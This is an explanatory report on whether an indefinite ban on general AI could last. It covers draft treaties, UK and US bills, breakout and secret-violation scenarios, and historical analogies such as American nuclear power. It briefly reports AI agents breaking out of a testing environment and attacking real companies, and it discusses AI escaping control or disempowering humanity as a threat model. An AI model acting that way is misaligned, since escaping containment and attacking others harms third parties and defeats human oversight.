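# Could a permanent ban on general AI last? The pressures that would wear it down over decades

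## What an indefinite ban on general AI would prohibit, and how it could end

An indefinite ban on general AI would have no end date and would prohibit building AI systems that match or exceed people in most intellectual work and can act on their own. Its supporters fear that nobody could control such systems, and that losing control of them could be irreversible and even lead to human extinction. Most supporters would still allow narrower AI. An indefinite ban could be meant to last forever or only until somebody shows that the technology is safe, and either kind might have to last for decades.

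As of December 2026, no such ban is in force anywhere, so any estimate of how long one would last has to rely on models, trends in AI, and the record of other long prohibitions.

### What counts as general AI

"Human-level AI" is a poor legal category, since people differ in ability and computers already outperform all of them at some tasks. In *Keep the Future Human*, an essay in favour of a ban, the physicist Aguirre (2025) replaces it with three properties that a system can have to varying degrees. Autonomy is independence of action, generality is the breadth of tasks a system can take on and adapt to, and intelligence is competence at those tasks. General AI combines all three at or above human level, and Aguirre sets the bar at the most capable humans. He objects to the combination because such a system could replace a person outright.

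The ban would still permit a Go program that beats every living player, because it can only play Go and does nothing until somebody starts a game. It would prohibit a system that a firm could set to work as a chemist one month and as a contracts lawyer the next, doing both jobs as well as the best people in them and planning for weeks with nobody checking.

Aguirre calls the AI that should remain "Tool AI". He expects it to contribute a great deal to medicine and science, and he would allow it to become very capable as long as people can control it to a matching degree. The legal proposals also allow models below a set training size, a cruder category that an inspector can recognise more easily. The rest of this report uses "permitted tools" to cover both.

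The gap between permitted and forbidden systems is fairly narrow, because developers can add autonomy to a general model after training by wrapping it in software that lets it plan and use other programs. When Aguirre wrote in March 2025, autonomy lagged behind the other properties. Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* recounts that in the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of their testing environment and attacked real companies.

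Some proposals target only superintelligence, meaning AI substantially better than people at all intellectual tasks, but in practice they tend to cover general AI too. A general system that could do AI research might build its own successors, and those might far exceed human ability within months or a few years, so a ban imposed only after superintelligence appeared could come too late.

### The proposals

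The shortest proposal is a public statement from October 2025. Its tens of thousands of signatories call for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that developers will do it safely and controllably. One signatory, writing for the British defence think tank RUSI, counts more than 800 prominent figures among them, including the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. The statement sets no date and names no body to decide when scientists have reached consensus.

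Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) turn a similar idea into treaty text in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian organisation that considers superintelligence built with present methods likely to be fatal. Their main unit is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. These operations run on specialised chips that are expensive and made by few firms, so inspectors can count the chips.

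The draft would prohibit any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would need neither. Scher and colleagues cite estimates that put two existing models above the ceiling, with the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 at about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B at about 5 × 10²⁴. People could keep using existing models, but nobody could train equally capable ones the same way.

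A second rule would forbid anyone to keep more than 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored sites. The H100 is an Nvidia data-centre chip, and sixteen of them cost roughly $500,000 in 2025. The two limits fit together. An H100 performs on the order of 10¹⁵ operations a second, and a training run might achieve half that rate, so sixteen chips would need about two weeks to reach 10²² FLOP and about four years to reach 10²⁴.

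Neither rule limits algorithmic progress, which lets developers reach the same ability with less compute and would make models trained just under the ceiling steadily more capable. The draft therefore also restricts research that advances toward superintelligence or would undermine verification. Inspectors would depend on interviews and whistleblowers to detect this research. This looks like the weakest part of the design, since research leaves far less evidence than a hall full of chips.

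A council that starts with the United States and China would govern the agreement. The halt would last until developers can build superintelligence safely, which could take decades. Scher and colleagues think their plan would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it today, but they concede that the political will does not exist.

Two national bills followed in 2026. The Labour MP Alex Sobel brought the British one to the House of Commons on 8 September. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI* explains that ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns against superintelligence, drafted it. Under the draft text, ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, an AI counts as superintelligent if it could seriously damage national security through its ability to neutralise or get round the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services and the police.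 The draft contains no FLOP number.

Nobody could safely try that test on a finished system, and most of the draft deals with precursors. Ministers would have to monitor computing capacity and make developers take precautions against improving certain AI skills, including hacking, manipulation, acquiring money and designing weapons. Work on automated AI research would be a crime punishable by up to life imprisonment. A system able to do most intellectual work could presumably do AI research too, so that clause would probably cover much of the work toward general AI without naming it. The offences would cover only activity in the United Kingdom, but the government would have to seek a worldwide agreement.

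In the United States, Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 23 September, and Representative Greg Casar introduced the House version a day later. The bill would ban superintelligence permanently and pause "advanced" AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had its staff and safety rules in place. According to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*, the House version generally counts a system as advanced if its training took at least 10²⁵ operations, a threshold that the head of the department would adjust every year. That threshold is ten times the ceiling that Scher and colleagues propose.

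How much the permanent part would prohibit depends on its wording, which the sponsors, Sanders and Casar, have described in two ways. Their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, covers systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of domains, which would include general AI. Their press release on the bill's introduction, which appears in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, covers systems that exceed people across most domains. Both versions also prohibit AI that could disempower humanity. An AI exactly as good as people at everything but unable to disempower humanity would be prohibited under the summary's wording but not the release's.

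The American prohibition on superintelligence is meant to be permanent, and the British draft is effectively permanent because it has no expiry clause. The October statement, the draft agreement, the American pause and Aguirre's ban are all conditional. Aguirre would allow stronger systems after a deliberate decision by humanity as a whole, once science and government are ready for them. Even a permanent statute lasts only until a later legislature repeals it, and a conditional treaty could easily outlast it if nobody ever satisfies the condition.

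### Where the proposals stand

Both American bills are in committee. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, writes that they are unlikely to pass in a Congress with Republican majorities. Global News' *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed in U.S. as rogue agent concerns ramp up* reports that President Trump told the UN General Assembly the day before the Senate bill appeared that the United States rejects any "globalist scheme to control AI".

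In Britain, more than 70 members of both Houses of Parliament asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support Sobel's bill. According to *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026), the government answered that a ban was not the right approach. *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026) reports that ministers were still open to narrower measures on national security. The Commons scheduled the bill's second reading for 13 November 2026, but bills from individual members very rarely become law without government support.

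Diplomacy has produced even less. Trump and Chinese president Xi Jinping agreed in November 2026 that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. The American treasury secretary disclosed this in an interview, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks includes it. The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* reports that in November 2026 the UN secretary-general was still asking member states to create a framework for managing AI risks by 2027.

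### Five ways for a ban to end

If some version of these proposals became law, it could stop working in at least five ways, some of which would leave its text unchanged.

- A state can withdraw lawfully, using whatever exit the agreement provides, and then build what it likes.
- A state or a company can break out openly. It starts building in plain sight, without the legal right to do so, and bets that nobody will stop it.
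- Somebody can violate the ban in secret while professing to keep it. Scher and colleagues expect attempts, and would have governments search for hidden chips through supply-chain records, power consumption and intelligence work.
- A legislature can repeal the ban, or the ban can lapse. The American pause has a lapse built in, since it would end once the new department was ready.
- Officials can empty it by exemption. They raise a threshold, narrow a definition or license a special case, and after enough of this the ban prohibits very little. This loosening, called boundary creep, needs no dramatic vote. The American secretary's yearly adjustment and the British minister's power to specify precursors could both serve it, though officials could use the same powers to tighten a ban as technology changed.

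Open breakout and secret violation are both forms of defection, which means breaking the ban to gain an advantage over those who keep it. Withdrawal and repeal are legal, so they are harder to punish.

Lifting a conditional ban because its conditions have been met would not be a failure. But a government that wants to leave the ban could declare the conditions met, and without an agreed test for scientific consensus, other governments might find it hard to prove otherwise.

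### What would wear it down

Erosion is any gradual process that makes one of these endings more likely. Four pressures matter most over decades.

The cost of building general AI falls over time, which makes a ban's limits less effective. If researchers keep finding better methods, a fixed FLOP limit will allow more capable systems each year. A limit on the number of chips also weakens if each chip becomes more powerful. Falling costs help secret violators most, because smaller projects are easier to hide.

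A new majority can repeal a ban passed by the previous one, unless the ban has since won support from both sides. The American bill comes from one wing of one party and goes against the sitting president's declared policy. Representative Yassamin Ansari, another of its backers, wants the ban and the pause at the top of the Democratic agenda "on day 1".

Generational change is slower than an election and harder to reverse. The bills of September 2026 followed a summer of incidents in which AI agents attacked real companies. Legislators in 2070 would know of that summer only from history, but they would experience the ban's drawbacks themselves.

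Companies also have a financial motive to build general AI. According to Aguirre, they could capture a significant fraction of the world's $100 trillion in yearly economic output by automating human labour. That motive could weaken if permitted tools satisfied much of the demand, or strengthen if those tools made the step to general AI look smaller and more profitable.

### Why one state's departure need not be the end

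A state that leaves the ban has changed its legal position, but it has not yet built general AI and may not want to. It might leave because it resents foreign inspectors, for example, and still share the fear behind the ban. Sobel argues in PoliticsHome that a superintelligent system would endanger the country that built it as much as the rest of the world. A government that believed him would have little reason to build one.

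A party that wanted to build general AI would need time to do it. This breakout time depends on its chips, its researchers and how far it is from the forbidden ability. It gives other parties a response window in which to detect and stop the attempt through sanctions, by cutting off chip supplies or, as a last resort, by disrupting the project. If detection takes *D* months, effective action then takes *A* months and breakout takes *B* months, they succeed when *D* + *A* is less than *B*.

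In a hypothetical case where the breakout time is 24 months, detection takes six months and a response takes twelve, the other states finish with six months to spare. If falling costs cut the breakout time to 15 months, the same detection and response finish three months too late. A lawful withdrawal gives the other states more time than a secret violation does. The departing state announces its withdrawal, so *D* is close to zero, and any notice period it honours before building adds to the window.

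The damage from a state leaving the ban would depend largely on which state left. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months, and that if both countries stopped without enforcement elsewhere, the next competitor would catch up in perhaps a couple of years. If either country left the ban, the remaining members would have little time to respond, and few would be strong enough to do so. A state with few chips and no access to the firms that make them could leave and pose no threat for years. Its exit could still weaken the ban if other governments took it as a sign that the ban was failing and began preparing to leave too.

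## The case that a permanent ban would eventually fail

Some of the strongest supporters of a ban do not expect it to last. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued for a worldwide halt in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They answer "No" at the start of *Can a monitoring regime last forever?*, a page on the book's website.

On this view, a permanent ban could end in two ways. Researchers would probably discover much more efficient methods of building AI, because no ban can stop research completely. If they didn't, some rogue actor might eventually evade the ban.

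The efficient methods could come from studying models that already exist. If researchers learned how today's language models work inside, they might be able to design new ones deliberately instead of growing them through training. Yudkowsky and Soares expect that researchers would learn enough to build AI much more cheaply long before they understood it fully enough to make it safe. A ban that let safety researchers keep studying existing models could therefore fail sooner.

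Yudkowsky and Soares accept that humanity could in theory stay at its present level forever, but they guess that this would take "draconian control of people's thoughts and activities". Counting chips, as the draft treaty proposes, works only while general AI needs a lot of them. If a small team could build it on ordinary computers, inspectors would have to police what people know and tell each other.

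The two would reject a permanent ban even if it needed no such control, because they want humanity's descendants to explore the stars and become whatever they wish. That preference isn't evidence that a ban couldn't last forever.

Their solution is to use the ban to gain time for biotechnology, which they hope will produce people far more intelligent than anyone alive, who would have a chance of getting superintelligence right on the first attempt. They expect a failed first attempt to kill everyone, and they think today's scientists rely too much on trial and error for a problem like that. Their ideal researcher would predict that an engineering project will finish on time and within budget only if it actually will.

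### Bostrom's conjecture

A more general argument doesn't depend on any view about AI. In *The Future of Humanity*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2009) proposed that if scientific and technological development efforts "do not effectively cease", people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. He called this the Technological Completion Conjecture, and by "possible" he meant consistent with physical laws and material constraints. General AI, if it is possible in that sense, would presumably provide such a capability.

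Bostrom argues that if everybody neglects a technology while the rest of science continues, somebody will eventually achieve the same capability anyway. They may reach it by an indirect route. If not, general progress in instruments and understanding eventually makes the neglected route so easy that even a tiny effort succeeds. A ban on general AI would cause this kind of neglect. Brain research might offer an indirect route, and cheaper chips would make the direct one easier.

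The conjecture predicts that someone will build general AI only on the condition that scientific and technological effort continues, and a ban is meant to stop that effort. But Bostrom's condition concerns science and technology as a whole, whereas a ban on general AI would close one field and leave chipmaking, mathematics and neuroscience running. For the conjecture to stop applying altogether, governments would have to suppress any research that might make general AI easier, which comes close to the draconian control that Yudkowsky and Soares have in mind.

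Supporters of a permanent ban could instead argue that general AI will be an exception. Bostrom says the conjecture could be false in two ways. A technology might be so difficult that even endless effort would never produce it, or people might be able to develop it but never do so, even though research continues elsewhere. A successful permanent ban would be an example of the second. So nobody can use the conjecture to prove that a ban must fail, because anyone who applies it to general AI has already assumed that no ban will succeed.

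The conjecture also sets no date, so a ban could hold for 500 years without contradicting it. Bostrom notes that obtaining a capability doesn't mean anyone will use it. People could have the chips and methods for general AI and still decline to build it, although their breakout time would be very short.

### Why Plan A has an end date

The AI Futures Project, a non-profit that forecasts AI progress, released the long scenario *AI 2040* on 9 July 2026. Its six authors, who include Thomas Larsen and the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, believe that people can slow superintelligence down but can't stave it off, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). In the scenario, superintelligence arrives in 2030 unless the American and Chinese governments act decisively. The scenario's central course of action, Plan A, delays it to 2040, and the authors present this plan as a recommendation,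 not a prediction.

The dates in this timetable come from ITmedia's *「AIがもたらす破滅の回避には米中合意が必要」 レポートが描く人類とAIの生存戦略*:

- In 2029, the United States and China agree to pause the development of new models. People go on using existing ones.
- By 2030, most of the world's countries have joined a consortium that governs AI development.
- Between 2030 and 2035, developers make AI more capable in stages, up to the level of top human experts.
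- Between 2035 and 2039, governments hold that ceiling in place while researchers work on alignment, the problem of making AI reliably do what people intend.
- From 2040, governments loosen the limits if the AI has proved safe, and superintelligence follows.

Plan A would therefore produce general AI by about 2035 and keep it inside monitored data centres. The full halt lasts only a couple of years, according to Semafor's *View*, and the plan delays superintelligence until 2040.

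Scott Alexander, who co-wrote the group's previous scenario and contributed some writing to this one, explains the need for an end date in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), speaking only for himself. He thinks the biggest danger of going too slowly is that the deal falls apart. He cites the START treaties, which limited American and Russian nuclear weapons for a few decades, and the Iran nuclear deal, which he says barely lasted two years. He thinks an AI deal would probably collapse if governments did nothing with it for fifty years, leaving everyone back where they started.

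The START example is weaker than it looks. RAND's *New START's Expiration Will Make the World Less Safe* (2026) recounts that the two governments negotiated the last of these treaties in 2010, extended it in 2021 and let it expire in February 2026. The treaty was clearly in trouble, since Russia had suspended its participation in 2023, but it also had a fixed term. Its end is therefore weaker evidence about a ban that would continue unless somebody acted to end it.

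Alexander's next reason is hidden chips. The AI Futures Project estimates that the two governments could find 98.5% of existing AI chips. The project calculates that if China hid the other 1.5% and used them to train the most dangerous AI it could, it would need somewhat more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly build better and better successors. Plan A is meant to be finished by about then.

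He also expects chips and algorithms to keep improving until a university's computers could train a dangerous AI. After that, no government could be sure a rival wasn't hiding a few machines. He thinks stopping this progress entirely could require a general economic slowdown or measures that seem authoritarian.

One commenter on the AI Futures Project announcement would accept such measures. The commenter expects researchers to discover an algorithm efficient enough to run superhuman AI on modest hardware, and would make it a crime to spread advanced AI research beyond people with security clearances and, ideally, illegal to pay or train AI researchers. One of the project's members replied that restricting speech would probably make it harder for the public to judge the risks of AI. Others doubt that the breakthrough is likely. A reply in *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A* points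 out that there have been few sudden improvements in AI design that work with far less compute than the leading models use.

Alexander argues that delaying AI to make it safe also prolongs people's exposure to nuclear war, engineered pandemics and other dangers that safe AI might help prevent. The scenario's main text leaves out this tradeoff. He expects the added danger to outweigh the added safety decades from now, not centuries.

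### Failure within years or within decades

The AI Futures Project also describes an alternative called Plan S, a nearly complete pause with no set length. The project's members respect this option, and one of them said it might even be better than Plan A. But *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* quotes them as writing that even a well-implemented Plan S "would plausibly collapse within a decade or so". They would rather restart AI development early, under good conditions, than late, during a chaotic race.

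That estimate is hard to square with their own precedent, the START treaties, which they say lasted thirty years. An AI shutdown may be less durable because its economic cost would be much higher, as the reviewer in *Plan A by AI 2040* points out. Under Plan A, the American government would share out income from AI, and each citizen would receive $45,000 in 2032, which would give voters a reason to keep the deal. Under Plan S there would be much less money to share. The $45,000 figure comes from a scenario in which the American economy grows by about 80% a year, a rate the reviewer considers high.

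In Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, Tom Davidson argues that more and more companies and countries would accumulate dangerous amounts of compute and software during the 2030s, which could make Plan A unstable. One secret project could then reach superintelligence within a week, and anyone who feared a rival was about to do this would be tempted to go first. The same problem would affect a permanent ban that let data centres for permitted tools keep growing. On a still more pessimistic view, each government would always gain by cheating, so a ban might not survive its first year.

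People who expect a ban to last for decades tend to think technology, not politics, would end it. One participant in the discussion of the AI Futures Project announcement estimates that heavy restrictions on chip supply could gain 15 to 30 years in many scenarios, even if algorithms kept improving. Plan S assumes that a strong taboo would make AI research at least ten times slower, so that three years of work at the old pace would take thirty or more. The reviewer in *Plan A by AI 2040* doubts that a taboo could slow research that much without massive surveillance.

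Yudkowsky and Soares need the longer estimate to be right. A commenter who works on human enhancement thinks genetic engineering of embryos is quite likely to succeed within a couple of decades, and that enhancing adults is much harder. If the embryo work took 20 years and the first children needed another 25 to become researchers, the ban would have to hold for 45 years. If it collapsed after 10 years, those researchers would arrive 35 years too late. One of the scenario's authors also doubts that the enhanced researchers would be more cautious, since many of the people racing to build superintelligence are already very intelligent.

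### The argument they share

Most of these writers could accept some version of the following argument.

1. Many governments and companies, and eventually smaller groups, could try to build general AI.
2. The cost of building it keeps falling, so more of them can afford to try and can hide the attempt.
3. The reward for building it keeps rising.
4. One success is enough to end the ban, because the system could give its builder power over everyone else or escape control altogether.
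5. The ban has no end date, so it has to survive every attempt that anybody ever makes.

The ban will eventually fail unless the yearly chance of failure shrinks quickly enough as the ban ages. Falling costs and rising rewards are reasons to expect that it won't, though better enforcement might reduce it. The AI Futures Project itself forecasts reliable lie detection for people, which it thinks would make international agreements more stable than ever. But a strict ban might rule out such tools if building them requires advanced AI.

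Yudkowsky and Soares would first give up the premise that the ban never ends, and would lift it once enhanced researchers were ready, however long that took. The AI Futures Project would give up the same premise but wants to finish by about 2040. They differ partly because they disagree about how dangerous superintelligence is. According to ITmedia, the project puts the chance of human extinction caused by AI at 10 to 30%, while Yudkowsky and Soares consider it close to certain if anyone builds superintelligence with present methods. On their view, a deadline would be of little use unless the problem had been solved by then.

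Plan A's date could also slip. Alexander says that if the AI systems of 2040 needed until 2100 to be sure superintelligence was safe, people should give them that long. His view assumes people can already trust those systems. If alignment research fell badly behind, governments would have to keep the ceiling in place indefinitely, amid the chips and software that worry Davidson.

Bostrom's conjecture supports the premise that costs fall, so someone persuaded by it would keep that premise and more readily give up the premise that the reward rises. People may know how to build something and still see no benefit in using it.

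Another commenter on the AI Futures Project announcement wants to tackle falling costs first, by having the United States and China destroy many existing chips, the factories that make them and the machines those factories depend on. If the deal later collapsed, rebuilding these and training cutting-edge AI again would take an estimated 10 to 20 years, during which governments could revive the ban. One of the project's members thought this might be as good as Plan A but warned that a hidden stock of 100,000 chips would give its owner a much bigger advantage in a world that had destroyed the rest. The commenter answered that most of those chips would probably break after about five years of use.

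The sponsors of the permanent American ban want no end date, so they can't drop the last premise and have to reject one of the other four. Sobel's argument that superintelligence would endanger the country that built it is an objection to the premise that the reward rises, but it works only as long as governments believe it.

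## The case that a ban could last as long as people want it

People who think a ban could last dispute the argument that every ban must eventually fail, because it assumes that the cost of building general AI will inevitably keep falling and the rewards will inevitably keep rising. Engineers make chips cheaper because somebody pays them to, and some societies have passed up valuable technologies for decades using only ordinary regulation.

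### American nuclear power

Jeffrey Heninger of AI Impacts, which studies how AI might develop, made the historical case in *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* (2023). He was answering writers who expected a world without advanced AI to end badly. Scott Alexander had estimated a more than 50% chance that people would end up dead or in a Venezuelan sort of decline within 100 years. Nora Belrose and Matthew Barnett feared that a lasting ban would require a global tyranny.

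Heninger imagines telling somebody in 1978 that the United States would build no new nuclear plants until 2023. The cause was the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which kept tightening its rules until new plants cost too much to build. The listener might have guessed instead that a war, an economic collapse or a police state lay ahead, because in 1973 the Atomic Energy Commission had projected that nuclear power would supply 55.8% of American electricity by 2000. None of those disasters happened. Nuclear power has supplied about 20% of the country's electricity since the late 1980s, and the economy grew through other industries.

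Heninger admits in a footnote that his dates make the case look slightly stronger than it is. He counts from the start of work on one plant in 1978 to the completion of another, Vogtle 3, in 2023. Builders broke ground on Vogtle 3 in 2013, so the gap between construction starts was about 35 years. Between 1978 and 2023, builders also finished older projects, including a Tennessee reactor begun in 1973 and completed in 2016. Alexander's claim in *Pause For Thought* (2023) that the commission prevented any plant from being built between 1975 and 2023 is therefore too strong.

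Some countries have avoided nuclear power without needing a police state. AI Impacts' case study *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023) estimates that they accept net losses of billions or tens of billions of dollars a year, and thousands or tens of thousands of lives, to do so.

The comparison is weaker as evidence about how long an AI ban would last. American utilities that gave up on reactors could burn coal or gas and sell the same electricity. Other countries kept building reactors without undoing American restraint, whereas one general AI built anywhere could end a worldwide ban. The reward of tens of billions of dollars a year is also small compared with the significant share of a $100 trillion world economy that Aguirre thinks companies could capture.

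In response to the point about other countries, Heninger argues that most innovation in an industry comes from one or a few cities, and that when regulation crushes such a cluster, the work usually doesn't move elsewhere. Countries that still build reactors use designs from before 1970. China's experimental molten salt reactor, for example, produces 2 megawatts of heat and follows an American one that produced 7 megawatts in the 1960s. On this evidence, American rules slowed nuclear research around the world, though they couldn't stop other countries from using what engineers already knew.

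However, AI has at least two such clusters. Scher and colleagues put the nearest Chinese company only about six months behind the American leaders, so rules in one country would leave a capable rival free to continue. Heninger's argument fits a ban that both countries join, because everyone else would then have to build a new cluster while the main suppliers of chips and expertise opposed them.

A commenter on *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* noted that a company can train and release an AI system within a year and perhaps recover its costs a few years later, so politicians see the benefits of AI sooner than they saw those of nuclear power. That should make strict rules harder to pass. Heninger's reply to the economic argument is that policymakers don't know AI will pay off so well, only that somebody is telling them it will, and the promoters of other technologies have made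 similar promises. This reply would become less convincing as permitted tools became more profitable.

### Other technologies that people left alone

AI Impacts keeps a list called *Incentivized technologies not pursued*, and nuclear power is one of its three investigated cases. The group calls these cases "resisted technological temptations", meaning that somebody could have expected to gain a lot from a technology but held back because of harms that would mostly fall on others.

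Geoengineering is the case with the largest yearly reward. Governments could spray fine particles into the upper atmosphere to reflect sunlight and cool the planet. AI Impacts puts the direct cost at $1 billion to $10 billion a year and the worldwide benefit at $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year by mid-century. A single large country could gain at least tens of billions, probably more than it would spend. Most climate scientists oppose research on this, which makes it hard to fund, and environmental groups campaign against particular experiments. Without the research, governments can't tell whether the risks are small, so they don't go ahead.

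The success of geoengineering's opponents is encouraging for a ban on general AI because it came early, when the work was cheap and few people had a stake in it. But most of the reward for geoengineering lies in the future. The temptation to use it will grow as the planet warms, and nobody knows whether governments will still resist it in 2050.

The third case is the human challenge trial, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine. AI Impacts estimates that the failure to use such trials against COVID-19 cost $1 trillion to $10 trillion and led to between 100,000 and a million deaths. It attributes the restraint to the incentives of the ethics boards that approve medical research. A board can expect blame if a volunteer dies, but hardly any if a thousand people die because a vaccine came late. American law has required such boards since 1974, and they can keep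 refusing even when the public isn't afraid. An agency that licensed AI development might act the same way, since people would blame it for a disaster it allowed but would rarely notice if it delayed a cure.

We can't estimate how often restraint works from these cases, because AI Impacts went looking for examples of it. Heninger says that most technologies face no ban or stifling regulation, but that technologies that sound frightening often do, and that the restrictions sometimes hold if people make a concerted effort. Most of his examples of worldwide pauses lasted about 50 years, which he considers useful evidence about a 100-year pause but much weaker evidence about a 1,000-year one.

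General AI should in one respect be easier to resist than anything on the list, because superintelligence, if Sobel is right, would endanger its builder too. A country that cools the planet might hurt its neighbours and still benefit overall.

### Stopping progress in chips and algorithms

None of these cases addresses the problem that Yudkowsky and Soares raise, that general AI may one day need so little computing power that inspectors would have to watch everybody. In a 2026 online debate among people concerned with AI safety, one writer thought it was probably possible, in principle, to train superintelligence on a laptop. But the writer argued that present training methods are so inefficient that a ban on data centres or powerful chips might still seriously slow AI, with inspections about as intrusive as those the International Atomic Energy Agency carries out at nuclear sites. Eventually,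 the writer thought, only something far more invasive would work.

Another participant replied that nobody has to let laptops become that capable. The participant estimated that the danger was more than 100 years away and said people would see it coming. If consumer hardware were becoming dangerous, society could stop making transistors more efficient and stop research on better algorithms. It could also use the intervening decades to design computers that protect their owners' privacy but can't run dangerous programs. For example, AI chips costing more than $1,000 could be restricted to running code with an approved digital signature. iPhones and game consoles already work this way, though their owners can also buy an unrestricted computer.

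Others doubted almost every part of this. One critic expected that within 10 to 15 years somebody could train a model better than today's best on equipment that barely counted as a data centre. The defender accepted this timetable if algorithms kept improving at their present speed, but saw no reason to allow that. The critic also pointed out that chips suited to AI have many other uses, including computer animation, so a government couldn't simply take them off the market. The defender would leave the chips on sale and control the code instead.

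A harder objection was that basic research could continue under a ban. Physicists have explored using lasers to enrich uranium since the 1970s, and a participant with a doctorate in physics believed that physicists could still work on the underlying lasers and publish the results almost anywhere. The authorities would step in only when somebody began to build an enrichment system. If AI research followed this pattern, scientists could make steady progress toward general AI in neighbouring fields without breaking any rules. The defender agreed that the pattern would be similar but thought such enforcement would be enough, because police would take an interest in a paper that announced a way to halve the cost of training, and companies wouldn't invest heavily in work they couldn't use. The defender was about 85% confident that cutting off industrial investment would keep independent researchers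 from succeeding any time soon.

A calculation from another online discussion gives this some support. A participant used the AI Futures Project's forecasting model to estimate the effect of halting growth in the supply of computing power for AI. By default, the model forecast that AI could do all the programming at an AI company by 2030. Stopping growth at the start of 2027 moved the date to 2039, because researchers need chips to test their ideas. Stopping it at the start of 2029 moved the date only to March 2031. So a limit on chips also slows progress in algorithms, but much less if it comes late. These results come from one model with one person's assumptions, and they describe a delay of years, not a permanent stop.

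Alexander makes a related case about liberty in *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* (2026), comparing Plan A's rules for AI chips with American rules for addictive medicines such as Xanax, which require factories and pharmacies to register and accept inspections. He concedes that the medicine rules burden doctors and patients with paperwork, missed prescriptions and occasional severe shortages. But a month's supply of Xanax costs about $14, and he doesn't think the rules have brought the country any closer to a surveillance state. The American government introduced several controls on AI chip sales in January 2026, including identity checks on buyers, and Alexander doesn't remember hearing about them at the time.

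He also explains how a ban could deal with consumer hardware. Training one leading model would take an estimated 5 to 10% of the world's phones and computers, and no government could secretly take over that many. If production were on course to double, governments could cap and tax it, or manufacturers could redesign their chips so that nobody could train AI with them. Without an AI-driven economic boom, production would reach that point in the mid-2030s.

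The estimate assumes today's algorithms. If researchers cut the computing power needed by a factor of ten, 0.5 to 1% of the world's devices would be enough, and if they cut it by a factor of a thousand, 0.005 to 0.01% would be. The case for a long ban therefore depends mainly on stopping algorithm research, which is harder to see than a chip factory. Alexander defends the chip rules as part of Plan A, which has to hold only until about 2040.

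The defender in the laptop debate conceded that a sudden breakthrough in training efficiency might justify giving up substantial civil liberties, and that in most possible futures the stigma and the regulations would break down at some point. The defender claimed only that a ban would be safe for a very long time as long as people kept both in place.

### Why a pause might be hard to lift

Some opponents of a ban worry that it would last too long. In a 2023 essay that Heninger quotes, Barnett estimated a 10 to 50% chance that society would legally restrict advanced AI with no fixed end date and hold back its spread for more than ten years.

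He points out that governments lift some moratoriums quickly and turn others into law. Scientists soon ended their voluntary pause on recombinant DNA research, which began in 1974. The pause on nuclear tests that began in 1958 led to a treaty in 1963 banning tests above ground. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Germany suspended part of its nuclear programme for a planned three months, and the suspension became part of a decision to close every plant.

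Barnett argues that an AI pause might go the same way. If companies had to prove that a new system was safe before they could build or release it, they might fail for decades, since an AI could hide its intentions even from people who examined it closely. People who feared for their jobs or disliked change would also join the original supporters in defending the pause.

His third reason is the compute overhang, the unused computing power that would build up during a pause. If factories kept making better chips, developers could use them all as soon as the pause ended, and AI might advance very suddenly. The jump would be larger after 20 years than after two. Governments would know this, so they would have more reason to extend the pause with each year that passed.

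But the unused chips would also shorten the breakout time of anyone who wanted to break the ban, which is the danger Davidson describes. Halting chip progress would keep this overhang smaller, so supporters who want to halt it can't also count on a growing overhang to keep the ban in place.

Critics and supporters of a pause can agree that it would become hard to end, even though they disagree about whether that would be good. In 2023 Barnett considered the evidence for an AI catastrophe weak and the economic benefits of AI enormous, so for him a pause that nobody could end would mean generations of lost wealth and medicine. Somebody who expects superintelligence to kill everyone would be glad if a pause were hard to end. Supporters of a conditional ban need it to be hard for politicians to lift too early, but they also need it to end once the work is safe.

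Barnett doesn't think inertia alone would be enough. He expects countries to have strong reasons to break away, as they do to become tax havens, and thinks that holding a pause together for more than a few decades would plausibly take a global police state. He predicts that voters and officials would be slow to repeal the rules at home, but other countries could still defect.

### What would have to keep the demand alive

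Heninger doubts that a police state would last longer than ordinary institutions. To make a ban last 1,000 years, he suggests building an institution that lasts for one generation, then convincing the next generation that it is worth keeping. If even the elite stopped believing in a police state, its powers wouldn't save it, because the people who had to use them would no longer want to. An institution with weaker powers would be more likely to last if it were better at winning people over.

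Yudkowsky and Soares also think persuasion matters most, at least for starting a ban. On *Can a technology really be stopped?*, a page of their book's website, they note that every American state requires a licensing exam for hairdressers, so governments are able to hold things back. They think the obstacle is that people don't understand the threat. They add that a ban would barely affect daily life, because people could keep the chatbots they already have. That would help at first, but forty years later voters might be comparing their lives with the cures and incomes that advocates of general AI were promising.

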